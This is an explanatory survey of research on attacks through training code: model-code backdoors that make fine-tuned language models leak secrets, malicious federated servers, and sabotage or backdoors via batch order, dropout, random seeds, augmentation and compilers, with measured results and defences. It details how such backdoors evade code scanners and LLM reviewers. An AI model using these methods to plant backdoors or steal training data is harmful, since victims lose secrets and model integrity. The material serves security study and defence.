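A text-generating model can leak data much more efficiently than a classifier because it can return a whole password in one answer. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, first released in April 2026, considers a company that downloads a language model, fine-tunes it offline on private data and then offers it to users as an online service. The attacker wrote the model code but can only send questions to the service and read its answers.

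While the company trains the model, the altered code searches each batch for text that looks like a secret, such as a phone number or an API key (a password that one program uses to access another). It then trains the model to reproduce each secret in reply to a query that the attacker can work out later. The reply includes a check value, so the attacker can distinguish a memorised secret from one the model made up.

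The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Public datasets contain few real secrets, so the researchers planted invented ones. These made up about 0.37% of the text, the natural proportion of private information in one of the datasets, a collection of company emails. The researchers counted a secret as recovered only if every character of the secret and its check value was correct.

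| Fine-tuning task | Planted secrets | Exact recovery | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | about 170 | 98.38% | −1.0% |
| Answering medical questions | about 400 | 100% | −2.4% |
| Writing email subject lines | about 850 | 99.08% | −2.9% |

The last column shows changes relative to a model fine-tuned with unaltered code. An earlier attack that relies on specially prepared weights recovered none of the secrets, because it needs familiar wording before the text it steals, and an API key is a random string that can appear anywhere.

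The result also held for three larger models with 7 or 8 billion weights, where recovery was between 98.8% and 100%. The effect on main-task performance varied more, from a slight improvement to a 6% loss. Recovery was 100% when all the weights were trained, and 90.4% with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at low precision.

Recovery falls quickly as secrets become more common. On the medical task, raising their share of the text from 0.37% to 0.68% cut recovery from 100% to 67%, and at 0.82% it was 17%. With a model of 8 billion weights, recovery at the two higher shares was 85% and 47%, which suggests that larger models will leak more. The number of secrets matters more than their length, since each one needs its own query and answer. A company whose data contain many phone numbers might therefore lose a smaller share of its secrets than one whose data contain only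 a few passwords.

These figures measure how well the model memorised invented secrets, and real ones could be harder to detect. In a separate detection test on the original emails, the code found 98.9% of the sensitive passages, and about 84% of the passages it selected were correct. The overall figures were similar on 18,302 other emails, but only a fifth of the passages it labelled as postal addresses contained one. The attacker must also write rules for each kind of secret in advance, and the researchers do not claim that their rules cover every format.

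The victim's training log gives little warning, because the reported loss can look normal even when the gradient has been altered. The attack made training take 13.8% longer and use 0.55% more memory. Four automated code scanners raised no alerts, and two language models missed the attack in all 30 of their reviews. One of these reviews, reproduced in the study, rated the unusual gradient handling as a high risk but treated it as a reliability problem. The researchers accept that a person who traced the flow of data through the code might find the attack, and they also suggest checking the size of each layer's updates and the structure of the computational graph.

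The attacker's queries might also reveal the attack, but they would be hard to notice because there are so few. Collecting about 850 secrets would take fewer than 900 queries, whereas Song and colleagues needed 170,000 for 17 photographs. The queries share a structure, however, so a service that limits or monitors repeated queries of the same form could hinder the attack.

### Whom an attack through model code can reach

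The secret-stealing code comes with one model, not with the framework, so it affects only people who train that model or a derivative that includes the same code. Even careful checks of the framework don't protect an organisation that runs a model's code without checking it.

Many organisations have to run such code. A model with a standard design can use code already in a library like transformers, but one with a new design needs its own, and users have to give permission for it to run, usually through a setting named `trust_remote_code`. *Secret Stealing Attacks* surveys the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and finds that nearly half require this permission. DeepSeek-V3.2 is one example, and thousands of models derived from such designs also need custom code.

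The proportion is much smaller across all shared models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. Hugging Face alone hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, so the overall share is about 2% at most. The exposure is concentrated in popular models with new architectures.

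Someone other than the model's original author can tamper with the code. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a legitimate model, alters its code and publishes the result as an improved version. An attacker could also hijack a respected maintainer's account, or replace the files in transit or in a local cache. This last method leaves the public repository unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the tampering.

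Custom model code runs with the same privileges as any other program the user starts, so on a connected machine a malicious author could use it to copy files and send them out. Hiding data in the model is useful mainly when the victim has blocked that route. Organisations that have isolated their training machines and consider that sufficient therefore have the most reason to worry about this attack.

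### When the organiser of the training supplies the code

In federated learning, several data holders train a shared model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to each data holder, called a client. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the updated weights, which the server combines. Hospitals might use this arrangement because their patient records stay on site.

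The server may also distribute the training code. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* examines how a dishonest server could alter this code to make the client's copy of the model memorise a set of training images, which the server then extracts from the returned weights. The attack doesn't require an outsider to compromise a public library, because the clients expect to receive code from the server. It reaches every client that runs the code and no one else.

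In a simulation with 20 clients, the server recovered all 512 images it targeted from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, and about 506 of 512 from another dataset. With higher-resolution pictures, it recovered about 64. Copies of small images were almost perfect at 128 images, but at 512 they were visibly degraded, though still recognisable. For a client with 4,000 images, memorising 512 of them added 19 seconds to a 33-second training run, an increase of nearly 60%.

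This server has an advantage over attackers who can only send queries, because it receives the weights as a normal part of the process. Secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates, removes much of that advantage. According to the paper, a malicious server could bypass the protocol in systems that also compress updates. Clients can prevent the attack more directly by running training code they have obtained and reviewed independently of the server.

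### Limiting what the model can memorise

The best-tested defence is differentially private training, usually known as DP-SGD. It limits how much any single example can contribute to the gradient and adds random noise, so the model cannot depend on one record strongly enough to memorise a secret.

DP-SGD reduced recovery in the secret-stealing attack to 0%, but it also removed more than half of the improvement expected from fine-tuning. Chen and Pattabiraman found that tightly limiting each example's contribution, even without added noise, cut the membership attack's identification rate to 4.7% but lowered accuracy by 14 points. The federated study added noise without limiting each example's contribution. At the stronger of two noise levels, the server still recovered 431 of 512 small images, but only 11 to 14 of 32 larger ones.

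The studies disagree about whether an attacker could evade DP-SGD. Chen and Pattabiraman treat it as impossible to evade, because it acts on the gradients from every part of the loss, including the malicious part. *Secret Stealing Attacks* argues that malicious model code could detect DP-SGD and switch it off, since both run in the same program. Chen and Pattabiraman assume that the altered code only computes a loss and defines a model. Python code can do more than that, so a defender should not rely on DP-SGD unless it runs somewhere the untrusted code cannot modify.

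Removing passwords and keys from the data before training avoids this problem, and probably reduces accuracy only slightly because a model rarely needs them. But filters miss things. *Secret Stealing Attacks* cites a 2026 finding by Canadian privacy regulators that sensitive information remained in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review. An organisation can replace any API keys that got through, which makes the leaked copies useless. Neither measure helps against membership inference, where the sensitive fact is that a record was in the training set.

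## Tampering with randomness, batch order and data augmentation

Before each training step, the framework picks examples at random, groups them into a batch and often alters them slightly. An attacker who controls the code for these steps can change what the model learns without touching the loss function or the stored dataset. The framework still computes the loss, gradient and weight update correctly for each batch.

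A model with a single weight shows why the order of examples matters. The weight starts at 0, and the dataset has four points, two at +1 and two at −1. The loss is half the squared distance between the weight and the current point, so the gradient is the weight minus the point. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves the weight halfway to the point.

| Order of points | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
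|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.125 | −0.5625 |
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5625 |

The ideal weight is 0, the average of the four points. The two runs end on opposite sides of it because each step halves the influence of all the earlier ones, so the last points count most. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first order ends much closer to 0, at about −0.0004. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) derive the general rule that, for small learning rates, the part of the result that depends on order grows with the square of the learning rate.

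### Attacks on the order of examples

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method of training on small random batches. The gradient of one batch can differ a lot from that of the whole dataset, but the errors cancel out on average when batches are random. Shumailov and colleagues point out that people rarely test or enforce this randomness.

The attack code sits between the stored data and the model, and could be in the data loader, the storage system or the operating system that handles file requests. An insider could make a similar change on a training cluster, and the alleged sabotage at ByteDance included changes to random seeds and data loaders.

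In the main version of the attack, the code can read each batch but has no access to the model, so it trains a smaller surrogate model on the same batches. The surrogate's losses indicate which examples are probably hard for the real model. During the first epoch (one full pass through the data), the code only collects examples and passes them on. After that, it sorts them by surrogate loss, for instance from easiest to hardest, and supplies them in that order. The attacker does not need to observe the training.

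Shumailov and colleagues tested four sorting rules on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small pictures with 10 and 100 categories, and on AG News, a set of news texts. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four rules.

| What the code controlled | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Order of batches, same batches every epoch | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
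| Order of batches, new batches every epoch | 89–90% | 72–75% | 90–91% |
| Which examples share a batch | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

Changing the order of whole batches had little effect when the examples in them changed from epoch to epoch, as they do in ordinary training. The larger losses in the second row probably come mostly from repetition. In those runs, the model kept training on the same groups of pictures with the same random crops and rotations, and it memorised them.

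Sorting individual examples did far more damage, because every batch then contained only easy or only hard examples. The figures in the last row overstate how well the attacked image models performed. They record each model's best epoch, which was the first one, before the sorting began. In almost all later epochs, the image models did about as well as random guessing.

No one would deploy a model that guesses at random, so this form of the attack is open sabotage. A brief attack is easier to miss. In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 model trained normally except in the tenth epoch, when the code sorted the batches from low to high loss. At epoch 100, the model's accuracy was still 3 percentage points lower than without the attack. The victim would get a slightly worse model or pay for extra training to make up the difference.

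A later experiment suggests that an attacker has to control much of the training order to do much harm. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, assumed full access to the model and arranged only the first 100 of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. For each position, they tried thousands of candidates and chose the one that pushed a layer's weights furthest in the negative direction. Accuracy after five epochs was 95.0%, compared with 95.9% for normal training. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the difference could be chance.

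### A backdoor made from clean examples

An attacker who controls the batches can also plant a backdoor, even if no training example contains the trigger. This works because the optimiser uses only the batch's average gradient. In the one-weight model, a batch of the points 1 and 3 gives the same gradient as the point 2, so the attacker can get the effect of training on a 2 without having one in the dataset.

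The attack first uses the surrogate to compute the gradient that a batch of triggered, wrongly labelled pictures would produce. It then draws several hundred random batches of clean, correctly labelled pictures and gives the model the one whose gradient is most similar. Examples can be repeated or left out, so the attacker needs more control than reordering alone allows. The approximation should improve with larger datasets because they offer more possible batches.

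The backdoor worked in 91% of cases when the trigger was a flag-like pattern spread over the whole picture and the code could use the real model's gradients. With only a surrogate model, this trigger worked in 49% to 68% of cases, depending on the batch size. An unaltered model gave the attacker's answer about 10% of the time. A trigger of nine white lines worked only 16% to 18% of the time with a surrogate, barely better than chance. In a text classifier, a string of 50 commas worked 58% of the time with batches of 32 examples and 3% of the time with batches of 128. Accuracy on pictures without a trigger hardly changed in any of these tests.

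By comparison, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss reached 99% with a single-pixel trigger. An attacker who could change either component would get a much more reliable backdoor by changing the loss function.

### Other random choices in training

Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed calculation that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists where training relies on such a generator and what an attacker could gain at each point.

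| Random choice | What a corrupted choice can do | Evidence of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples to hold back for testing | Leave out particular examples or classes | None cited |
| Which examples form a batch | Slow training, reduce accuracy, plant a backdoor | Experiments |
| How to alter each example | Plant a backdoor | Experiments |
| Starting weights | Slow or prevent learning | Experiments |
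| Which neurons to switch off during a step | Ruin the whole model or one class | Experiments |
| Noise added for privacy | Expose training data | Worked example only |

Most of these experiments come from earlier papers. In their only tampering, Prabhu and colleagues made PyTorch draw starting weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. They did this to test a safeguard and don't report how it affected the model.

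A more harmful attack rearranges ordinary starting weights without changing their values, so a check of their overall distribution would not detect it. *Let the Neurons Die* explains that a common type of neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and then receives no gradient through that output. An attacker can arrange the weights so that negative contributions are concentrated in the same places and many neurons never become active. Theoretical work on undetectable backdoors also uses tampered starting values.

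Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the model doesn't come to depend on a few of them. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) altered this function to choose the neurons deliberately while still switching off the expected number. When it always picked the neurons with the largest outputs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 10.5%. This version needs no access to labels or to any other part of the training code. It worked at PyTorch's default dropout rate of one half, but models largely recovered when the rate was low.

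Another version of the attack makes a model's predictions of one class less reliable without lowering its overall accuracy. The code reserves a tenth of the neurons in a layer and trains them only on a few examples of the chosen class, which biases them towards it. In one test on CIFAR-100, the attacked model labelled far too many images as apples, and only 47.1% of its "apple" answers were correct, compared with 81.7% normally. Its overall accuracy was 61.2%, against an average of 60.9% for unaltered models, so checking only overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

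That result is the best of several runs, and a blind attacker gets only one. The attack also needs the correct labels. Yuan and colleagues built a variant that doesn't need them because it groups similar examples, but it can't choose which class to harm. All the tests used image classifiers with dropout near the output. A model trained without dropout is not exposed to the attack.

A customer who suspected such an attack would have trouble proving it, since any particular set of neurons could have been selected by chance. Recording every choice for later statistical analysis would take a lot of resources.

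### Predictable noise and differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any single record. Take two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models. A training method is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if it always satisfies

P(model from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(model from *D*′ is in *S*) + δ

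With ε = 0.1 and δ close to zero, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. DP-SGD, the defence described in the previous section, uses random noise to enforce this kind of limit.

The limit holds only if the attacker cannot predict the noise. If one entry of a published gradient is 4.9 and the attacker knows that the noise was 1.7, they can subtract it to recover the true value, 3.2.

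Prabhu and colleagues found a case where an attacker could predict the random noise used for privacy without any tampering. TensorFlow Federated, a library for federated learning, can take the seed for this noise from the server's clock and then increase it by a known amount each round. A malicious participant who knows the server's start time to within ten seconds has about ten million possible seeds to try, one for each microsecond, or about 23 bits. An ordinary computer can search that many offline. The participant could then reproduce the noise for every round, remove it and use known methods to reconstruct other participants' data from the gradients. The paper describes this attack but does not carry it out.

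Someone who can alter a privacy library could create the same weakness on purpose by changing where the seed comes from. The code would still add the right amount of noise, and a reviewer who noticed the change could easily mistake it for carelessness.

A cryptographically secure generator with a secret, unpredictable seed prevents the problem, because no one without the seed can feasibly distinguish its output from true randomness. Opacus, a privacy library for PyTorch, offers such a generator but leaves it off by default because it is slow. The generator also needs a package that hasn't been updated since 2021 and doesn't work with current versions of PyTorch without extra effort. TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy don't offer a secure generator.

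Privacy auditing tools can miss an insecure random number generator. Prabhu and colleagues ran one, DeltaSiege, on Opacus with and without the secure generator, and it reported about the same number of privacy violations both times. The tool checks the distribution of the noise, which can be correct even when an attacker knows every value.

### Checking the random numbers

A careful attacker can tamper with a random number generator in ways that statistical tests don't detect. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered one bit in every 64 produced by the default generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. NIST's standard tests for random numbers, run with their default settings, did not detect the change. The altered generator distorted a safety measurement by a factor of up to 81. This measurement estimates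 how far someone can change an input before the model's answer might change. The attack affects the evaluation of a model, so it isn't code poisoning as defined here, but the same tests would also miss this change in a generator used for training.

Backdoored random number generators have a precedent in cryptography. Dahiya and colleagues describe how the US National Security Agency promoted a generator that researchers already suspected of containing a backdoor. The security company RSA still made it the default in its encryption library, and documents leaked in 2013 confirmed a programme to weaken encryption standards.

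Prabhu and colleagues proposed a tool called RNGGuard and built a version for PyTorch. It first scans the framework's source code to find every function that depends on random numbers. The user then loads RNGGuard at the start of a training script, and it replaces insecure functions in memory with versions that use safe seeds or, where privacy requires it, a secure generator. An optional second mode tests samples of the random numbers during training and warns the user if they don't fit the expected distribution. RNGGuard detected the altered starting weights both by checking the code and by testing the numbers.

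Replacing the functions slows training much less than testing the numbers does. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds with the replacements and 132 seconds with the tests. For private training, the researchers ran the tests in parallel and checked only every tenth sequence, which brought the time down to 108 seconds, about twice the 55 seconds it took without RNGGuard. The tool issues a warning when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so even a perfect generator will trigger about one false warning in every hundred tests.

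RNGGuard protects better against careless code than against deliberate tampering. It secures the source of the random numbers but has less control over what other code does with them. A data loader could draw a random order, discard it and sort the examples by loss, and the generator would still pass every test of randomness. RNGGuard also runs in the same Python program as the framework, so malicious code there could in principle undo its replacements.

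Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. One way is to record the seed. Anyone with a clean copy of the same software could then recompute the order of the examples, or which neurons dropout should have switched off, and compare the result with what happened during training. Privacy noise needs a separate seed because its seed has to stay secret.

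### Backdoors in data augmentation

Data augmentation means randomly cropping, rotating or recolouring training pictures so that the model learns to ignore such differences. Developers often take augmentation code from outside libraries, and this code normally changes the examples in memory. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates three ways to use it to plant backdoors.

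| Altered augmentation | Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, clean → backdoored | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45° | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% → 94.7% | 100% |
| Generated pictures | Handwritten digits | 99.3% → 83.3% | 99.7% |
| Mixtures of altered copies | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% → 79.1% | 95.8% |

The rotation attack is the simplest. The altered function rotates some of the pictures and changes their labels to the attacker's choice, so rotation becomes the trigger. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by rotating a picture, although ordinary users might also do this by accident and expose it. Inverting colours and blurring worked about as well. A reviewer would probably notice a cropping or rotation function that changes labels, but label changes are normal in CutMix, a common technique that pastes part of one picture into another and blends their labels. Backdoors hidden in CutMix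 worked 99% of the time on CIFAR-10.

The second attack uses a generator network that produces variations of the training pictures. Rance and colleagues trained the network so that it sometimes turned a picture of a 1 into a 0 with the trigger added. The picture kept the label "1", so the classifier learned to read triggered zeros as ones. The code contains nothing suspicious because the malicious behaviour is in the generator's weights. However, a 16-point loss of accuracy on a task as easy as reading digits would alarm most users.

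The third attack alters AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture in random proportions. The malicious version instead calculates proportions that make the batch's gradient resemble that of a triggered batch, much as the batch-order attack selects clean pictures to do this. Unmodified AugMix could have produced every one of these pictures, and all the labels are correct, so inspecting the augmented data doesn't reveal the attack. However, the calculation takes 200 optimisation steps per batch, which noticeably slows training, and a careful reader could find it in the code.

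Rance and colleagues present the third attack as an improvement on the best batch-order backdoor, with a success rate of 95.8% compared with 91%. But the two tests used different models. The surrogate in the AugMix test also had the same architecture as the victim's model. A blind attacker would have that advantage only by guessing the architecture correctly.

### Comparison with an altered loss function

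| Altered part | What the code needs | Measured effect | What a reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss function | Model, examples and labels | Backdoors up to 99% accurate, with little loss of ordinary accuracy | Extra runs of the model and a second loss |
| Batch order | Examples and labels, plus computing power for a surrogate | Image models reduced to guessing, or backdoors up to 68% accurate without access to the model | A second model in the data-handling code, if the attack is in the framework at all |
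| Dropout | The layer's values, plus labels for some attacks | Whole model or one class ruined | Sorting or selection in place of a random draw |
| Seed for privacy noise | The seed only | Loss of the privacy guarantee, not tested in practice | A small change that looks like a mistake |
| Augmentation | Examples, and labels for the simplest attack | Backdoors up to 100% accurate, with little loss of ordinary accuracy | Changed labels, or nothing if the attack is in a generator's weights |

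For an attacker who wants a backdoor, augmentation is the only serious alternative to the loss function. The rotation attack is just as accurate as one on the loss function, needs no access to the model, and adds almost no computing time, since it only changes examples that the framework would process anyway. But it affects only people who use that augmentation function, mostly for images, whereas every training run needs a loss.

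Batch-order attacks are less reliable and need much more code, but that code can be in storage software that machine learning engineers never review. Tampering with dropout or a seed takes only a few lines, but its effects are mostly sabotage or lost privacy. None of these experiments used such tampering to make a model give chosen answers to a trigger.

A reviewer who reads only the loss code would miss all of these changes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's proposed check of the computational graph would also miss changes to batch order and augmentation, because both happen before the data enters the graph.

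## Tampering through compilers and numerical kernels

A deep learning compiler converts the operations that the framework has recorded into code that runs faster. Reviewing the model and the loss function therefore does not cover the instructions that the chip will run. An attacker could alter the compiler, or supply a model that behaves differently after an unaltered compiler has processed it. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on finished models, but for training, the evidence so far concerns accidental errors.

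### How a compiler rewrites a model

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`. The first follows the user's Python program as it runs and collects the operations in a graph. The second simplifies the graph and writes low-level code for it, in C++ for ordinary processors or in Triton, a language for graphics processors. In the third, a conventional compiler turns this code into machine instructions.

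Much of the speed comes from fusion. Without a compiler, PyTorch typically runs a separate kernel for each operation, and each kernel writes its result to memory for the next one to read. A fused kernel performs several operations together. The compiler can also compute constants in advance. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two operations compute ((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, and the compiler replaces them with 0.1*x* + 0.2.

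In *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)*, the PyTorch developer ezyang (2025) puts the typical speedup from torch.compile at 1.5 to 2 times. The compiler also fuses operations in the backward pass, and it can choose between several matrix multiplication kernels, including Nvidia's cuBLAS. It therefore affects how the framework calculates gradients as well as outputs.

### Why compiled results differ without tampering

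Two versions of a formula that are equal in algebra can give different results on a computer. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Compilers routinely change the order of such operations.

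Compilation usually changes a model's outputs very little. Chen and colleagues ran three image models on 100 test images each, before and after compilation, using three compilers on two kinds of chip. The largest differences in the outputs ranged from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², and the predicted label never changed.

Training often uses low-precision 16-bit numbers. Uncompiled PyTorch rounds to 16 bits after each operation, but compiled code that fuses several operations can keep more precise values and round only after the last one. ezyang calls this the biggest source of disagreement between compiled and uncompiled PyTorch. Users can turn on a setting that restores the extra rounding, but using a different kernel or adding numbers in a different order can still change the last digits.

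A small mismatch between a compiled model and an uncompiled one is not evidence of tampering, so anyone comparing them has to allow a margin of error. A margin of 10⁻⁶ does not guarantee that both models will always give the same answer.

### An altered compiler that inserts a backdoor

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an altered version of TVM, a compiler widely used to prepare finished models for deployment. The altered compiler adds operations that check each input for a trigger and, if they find it, replace the model's output with the attacker's. The weights and the results for all other inputs stay the same.

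In text, the trigger is a particular sequence of gaps between occurrences of a common word such as "and". In one demonstration, a filter for harmful content caught a violent threat but let through a similar one whose "and"s were spaced to match the trigger. In images, the trigger is a faint pattern in a 10 × 10 pixel patch.

The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs and did not reduce ordinary accuracy. This result is less surprising than it would be for an altered loss function, because the compiler adds an exact rule to the program and the model does not have to learn the backdoor.

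Ordinary testing is very unlikely to set off the backdoor. Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for their text trigger and found no match. But they conservatively estimate that there are only about 4.8 million possible spacings of that kind, so a determined defender who knew the scheme could try them all on a fast classifier. The image trigger has 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to search.

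The backdoor could reach a victim in three ways:

- The victim downloads a model that someone else has already compiled.
- The victim installs a tampered copy of the compiler.
- A genuine compiler project accepts malicious code, for example in a contribution that adds support for a new chip.

Reviewing a project's public source code helps only against malicious contributions. Clifford and colleagues expect automated code analysis to miss these, because the added code contains no ordinary programming error. A person would have to read the code line by line to find them, which they say rarely happens with tools this complex.

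Checks of the training data or the weights cannot find the backdoor because it is in neither, but it leaves traces in the compiled program. When the researchers decompiled an infected language model, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of about 12,000. They think such traces can be found by someone who knows the exact attack, but not in general.

A user could also run the model twice, once with slight random noise added to the input, and check whether the answers are completely different. This doubles the computation, and a sturdier trigger might survive the noise. Clifford and colleagues recommend that users of safety-critical models refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers that no one can verify. Reproducible builds can help users verify a compiler by tying its installed files to its source. The underlying problem has been known since at least 1984, when Ken Thompson,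 a creator of Unix, showed that a malicious compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean.

ImpNet does not affect what the model learns, so it is not code poisoning as defined here. It is also easier to repair, because the clean weights still exist and the owner can remove the backdoor by recompiling them with an unaltered compiler. Retraining the model but using the same compiler would bring the backdoor back.

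### A genuine compiler and a malicious model

Chen and colleagues demonstrated an attack that works even when the compiler is verified. The attacker publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face, and the victim downloads it, tests it, compiles it with an official compiler and deploys it. The attacker has prepared the weights so that the trigger has no effect before compilation, but the small rounding differences that compilation introduces activate the backdoor.

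In the main tests, the researchers compiled six image models with each of three compilers (`torch.compile`, TVM and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime) and ran them on both a CPU and a GPU. The table shows how often triggered images produced the attacker's chosen answer, with ranges across the six combinations of compiler and chip.

| Model | Dataset | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
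| ConvNet | CIFAR-10 | 10.4–10.8% | 100% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 9.7–10.0% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.3–1.5% | 99.99–100% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | about 1% | 99.94–99.98% |
| ResNet34 | TinyImageNet | 0.6–1.9% | 99.88–100% |
| ResNeXt29 | TinyImageNet | 0.6–1.1% | 96.64–100% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 100%, but only the two CIFAR-10 models reached exactly that figure. The results before compilation are close to random guessing. The attack also reached 100% on the ConvNet with two other compilers, TensorRT and one based on MLIR. With the language models BERT and RoBERTa, used to classify programs and reviews, success rose from 1–19% before compilation to 99% afterwards.

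Four backdoor scanners found nothing unusual in the uncompiled image models. On ordinary images, the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The prepared models were 0.3 to 3 percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but someone who downloads a model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

In the main tests, the attacker used the same compiler as the victim. With a different compiler or chip, the backdoor worked in only some cases. An attacker can also use this dependence to hide a backdoor. One model responded to the trigger 99.8% of the time with `torch.compile` on a graphics processor, but no more often than chance in the other five combinations of compiler and chip. A safety test on a different chip would have missed the backdoor, so the victim needs to test the exact compiled program they will deploy.

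Fine-tuning the model before compilation partly defends against the attack. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 24% and 18% for the two CIFAR-10 models, and from almost 100% to 5% for ResNet18. The corresponding rates for clean models are about 10%, 10% and 1%.

Chen and colleagues also looked for patterns that would change the answers of unaltered models after compilation, and found them for 31 of the 100 popular Hugging Face models they tested. They deliberately searched for images on which a model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could change the result. The resulting patterns were fairly large. These results do not suggest that anyone had planted a backdoor, but they do show that agreement on a sample of ordinary images, like the 100 in the first experiment, cannot prove that compilation preserves every answer.

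### Accidental errors in PyTorch's compiler

Compilation normally causes rounding differences, but compiler bugs can also produce wrong results. Li and colleagues studied bugs that make `torch.compile` return wrong outputs without a crash or warning. They started with 2,542 closed reports on PyTorch's GitHub page from April 2023 to April 2025 and manually removed requests for help, crashes, duplicates and unconfirmed cases, which left 116 bugs with known causes.

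| Where the error arose | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the model's operations | 18 | Dropped an instruction that sets the state of the random number generator |
| Reusing a stored graph | 5 | Returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 instead of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Breaking operations into simpler ones | 21 | Rearranged data wrongly when a setting was negative |
| Writing low-level code | 23 | Used a less accurate formula for a mathematical function |
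| Changing data in place | 25 | Changed the wrong elements when variables shared memory |
| Tracking the layout of data in memory | 14 | Read the wrong numbers |
| Other | 10 | Used a compiler setting that permits unsafe arithmetic shortcuts |

One defence is to record random seeds so that someone can replay a run later. If the compiler has dropped the instruction that sets the seed, as in the first example, an honest replay may not match the original run.

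Users and developers reported these bugs. Li and colleagues tried five automated testing tools on the 77 bugs they could reproduce, and together the tools found only 26. They found none of the 15 errors in recording or reusing the graph, partly because most tools run a compiled model only once and some errors appear only on later runs.

The researchers then built their own tool, AlignGuard, which uses a language model to vary PyTorch's existing tests in ways that resemble past bugs. It found 23 new errors. The developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. Three of the errors made compiled models draw different random numbers than uncompiled models did.

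Existing automated tools find crashes more easily than silent errors, which are what a deliberate alteration would cause. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 42 confirmed bugs, of which 36 caused crashes and 6 silently gave inconsistent results.

### Correct outputs with wrong gradients

Li and colleagues selected bugs by their effect on outputs and did not count how many affected gradients. A bug can affect one without affecting the other. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) describes a PyTorch bug in which a compiled model gave correct outputs but returned no gradients for some of its weights. In another, a compiled model kept using its old weights after the user loaded new ones.

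In the one-weight example from the start, a missing gradient would leave *w* at 2. The framework would correctly report a loss of 2.5 at every step, and the user would soon notice that it wasn't falling. In a large model, training could still update the other weights and reduce the total loss, so the fault would be much harder to see. A test that compares only outputs would miss the error in both cases.

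There is less evidence about how often such bugs spoil real training runs. Li and colleagues write that one such bug stopped OLMo, an openly published language model, from converging. However, the bug report they cite is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0", which suggests that the problem may have been in the evaluations run during training.

### Whether anyone has attacked compiled training

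No demonstration of a deliberate attack on compiled training has turned up, although one may exist. Clifford and colleagues note that compilation for training also gives attackers opportunities, but did not test any. The PyTorch bugs show that wrong calculations can get past existing tests, but not that an attacker could use a compiler to teach a model a chosen behaviour.

In principle, an altered compiler could do more than an altered loss function, because it generates the code for the backward pass and could change the gradients directly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's proposed check of the computational graph might not detect this, since the compiler could make the change after the framework had recorded the correct graph.

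The attacker's main difficulty would be that the altered code may have little information about the training task. Users can choose how much of the training loop to compile, and some compile only the repeated blocks inside a model. The compiler then never processes the labels or the loss, which a backdoor like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's needs. An altered matrix-multiplication kernel would receive only two matrices, with no information about the task. It could easily make training worse, but planting a particular backdoor would probably be much harder.

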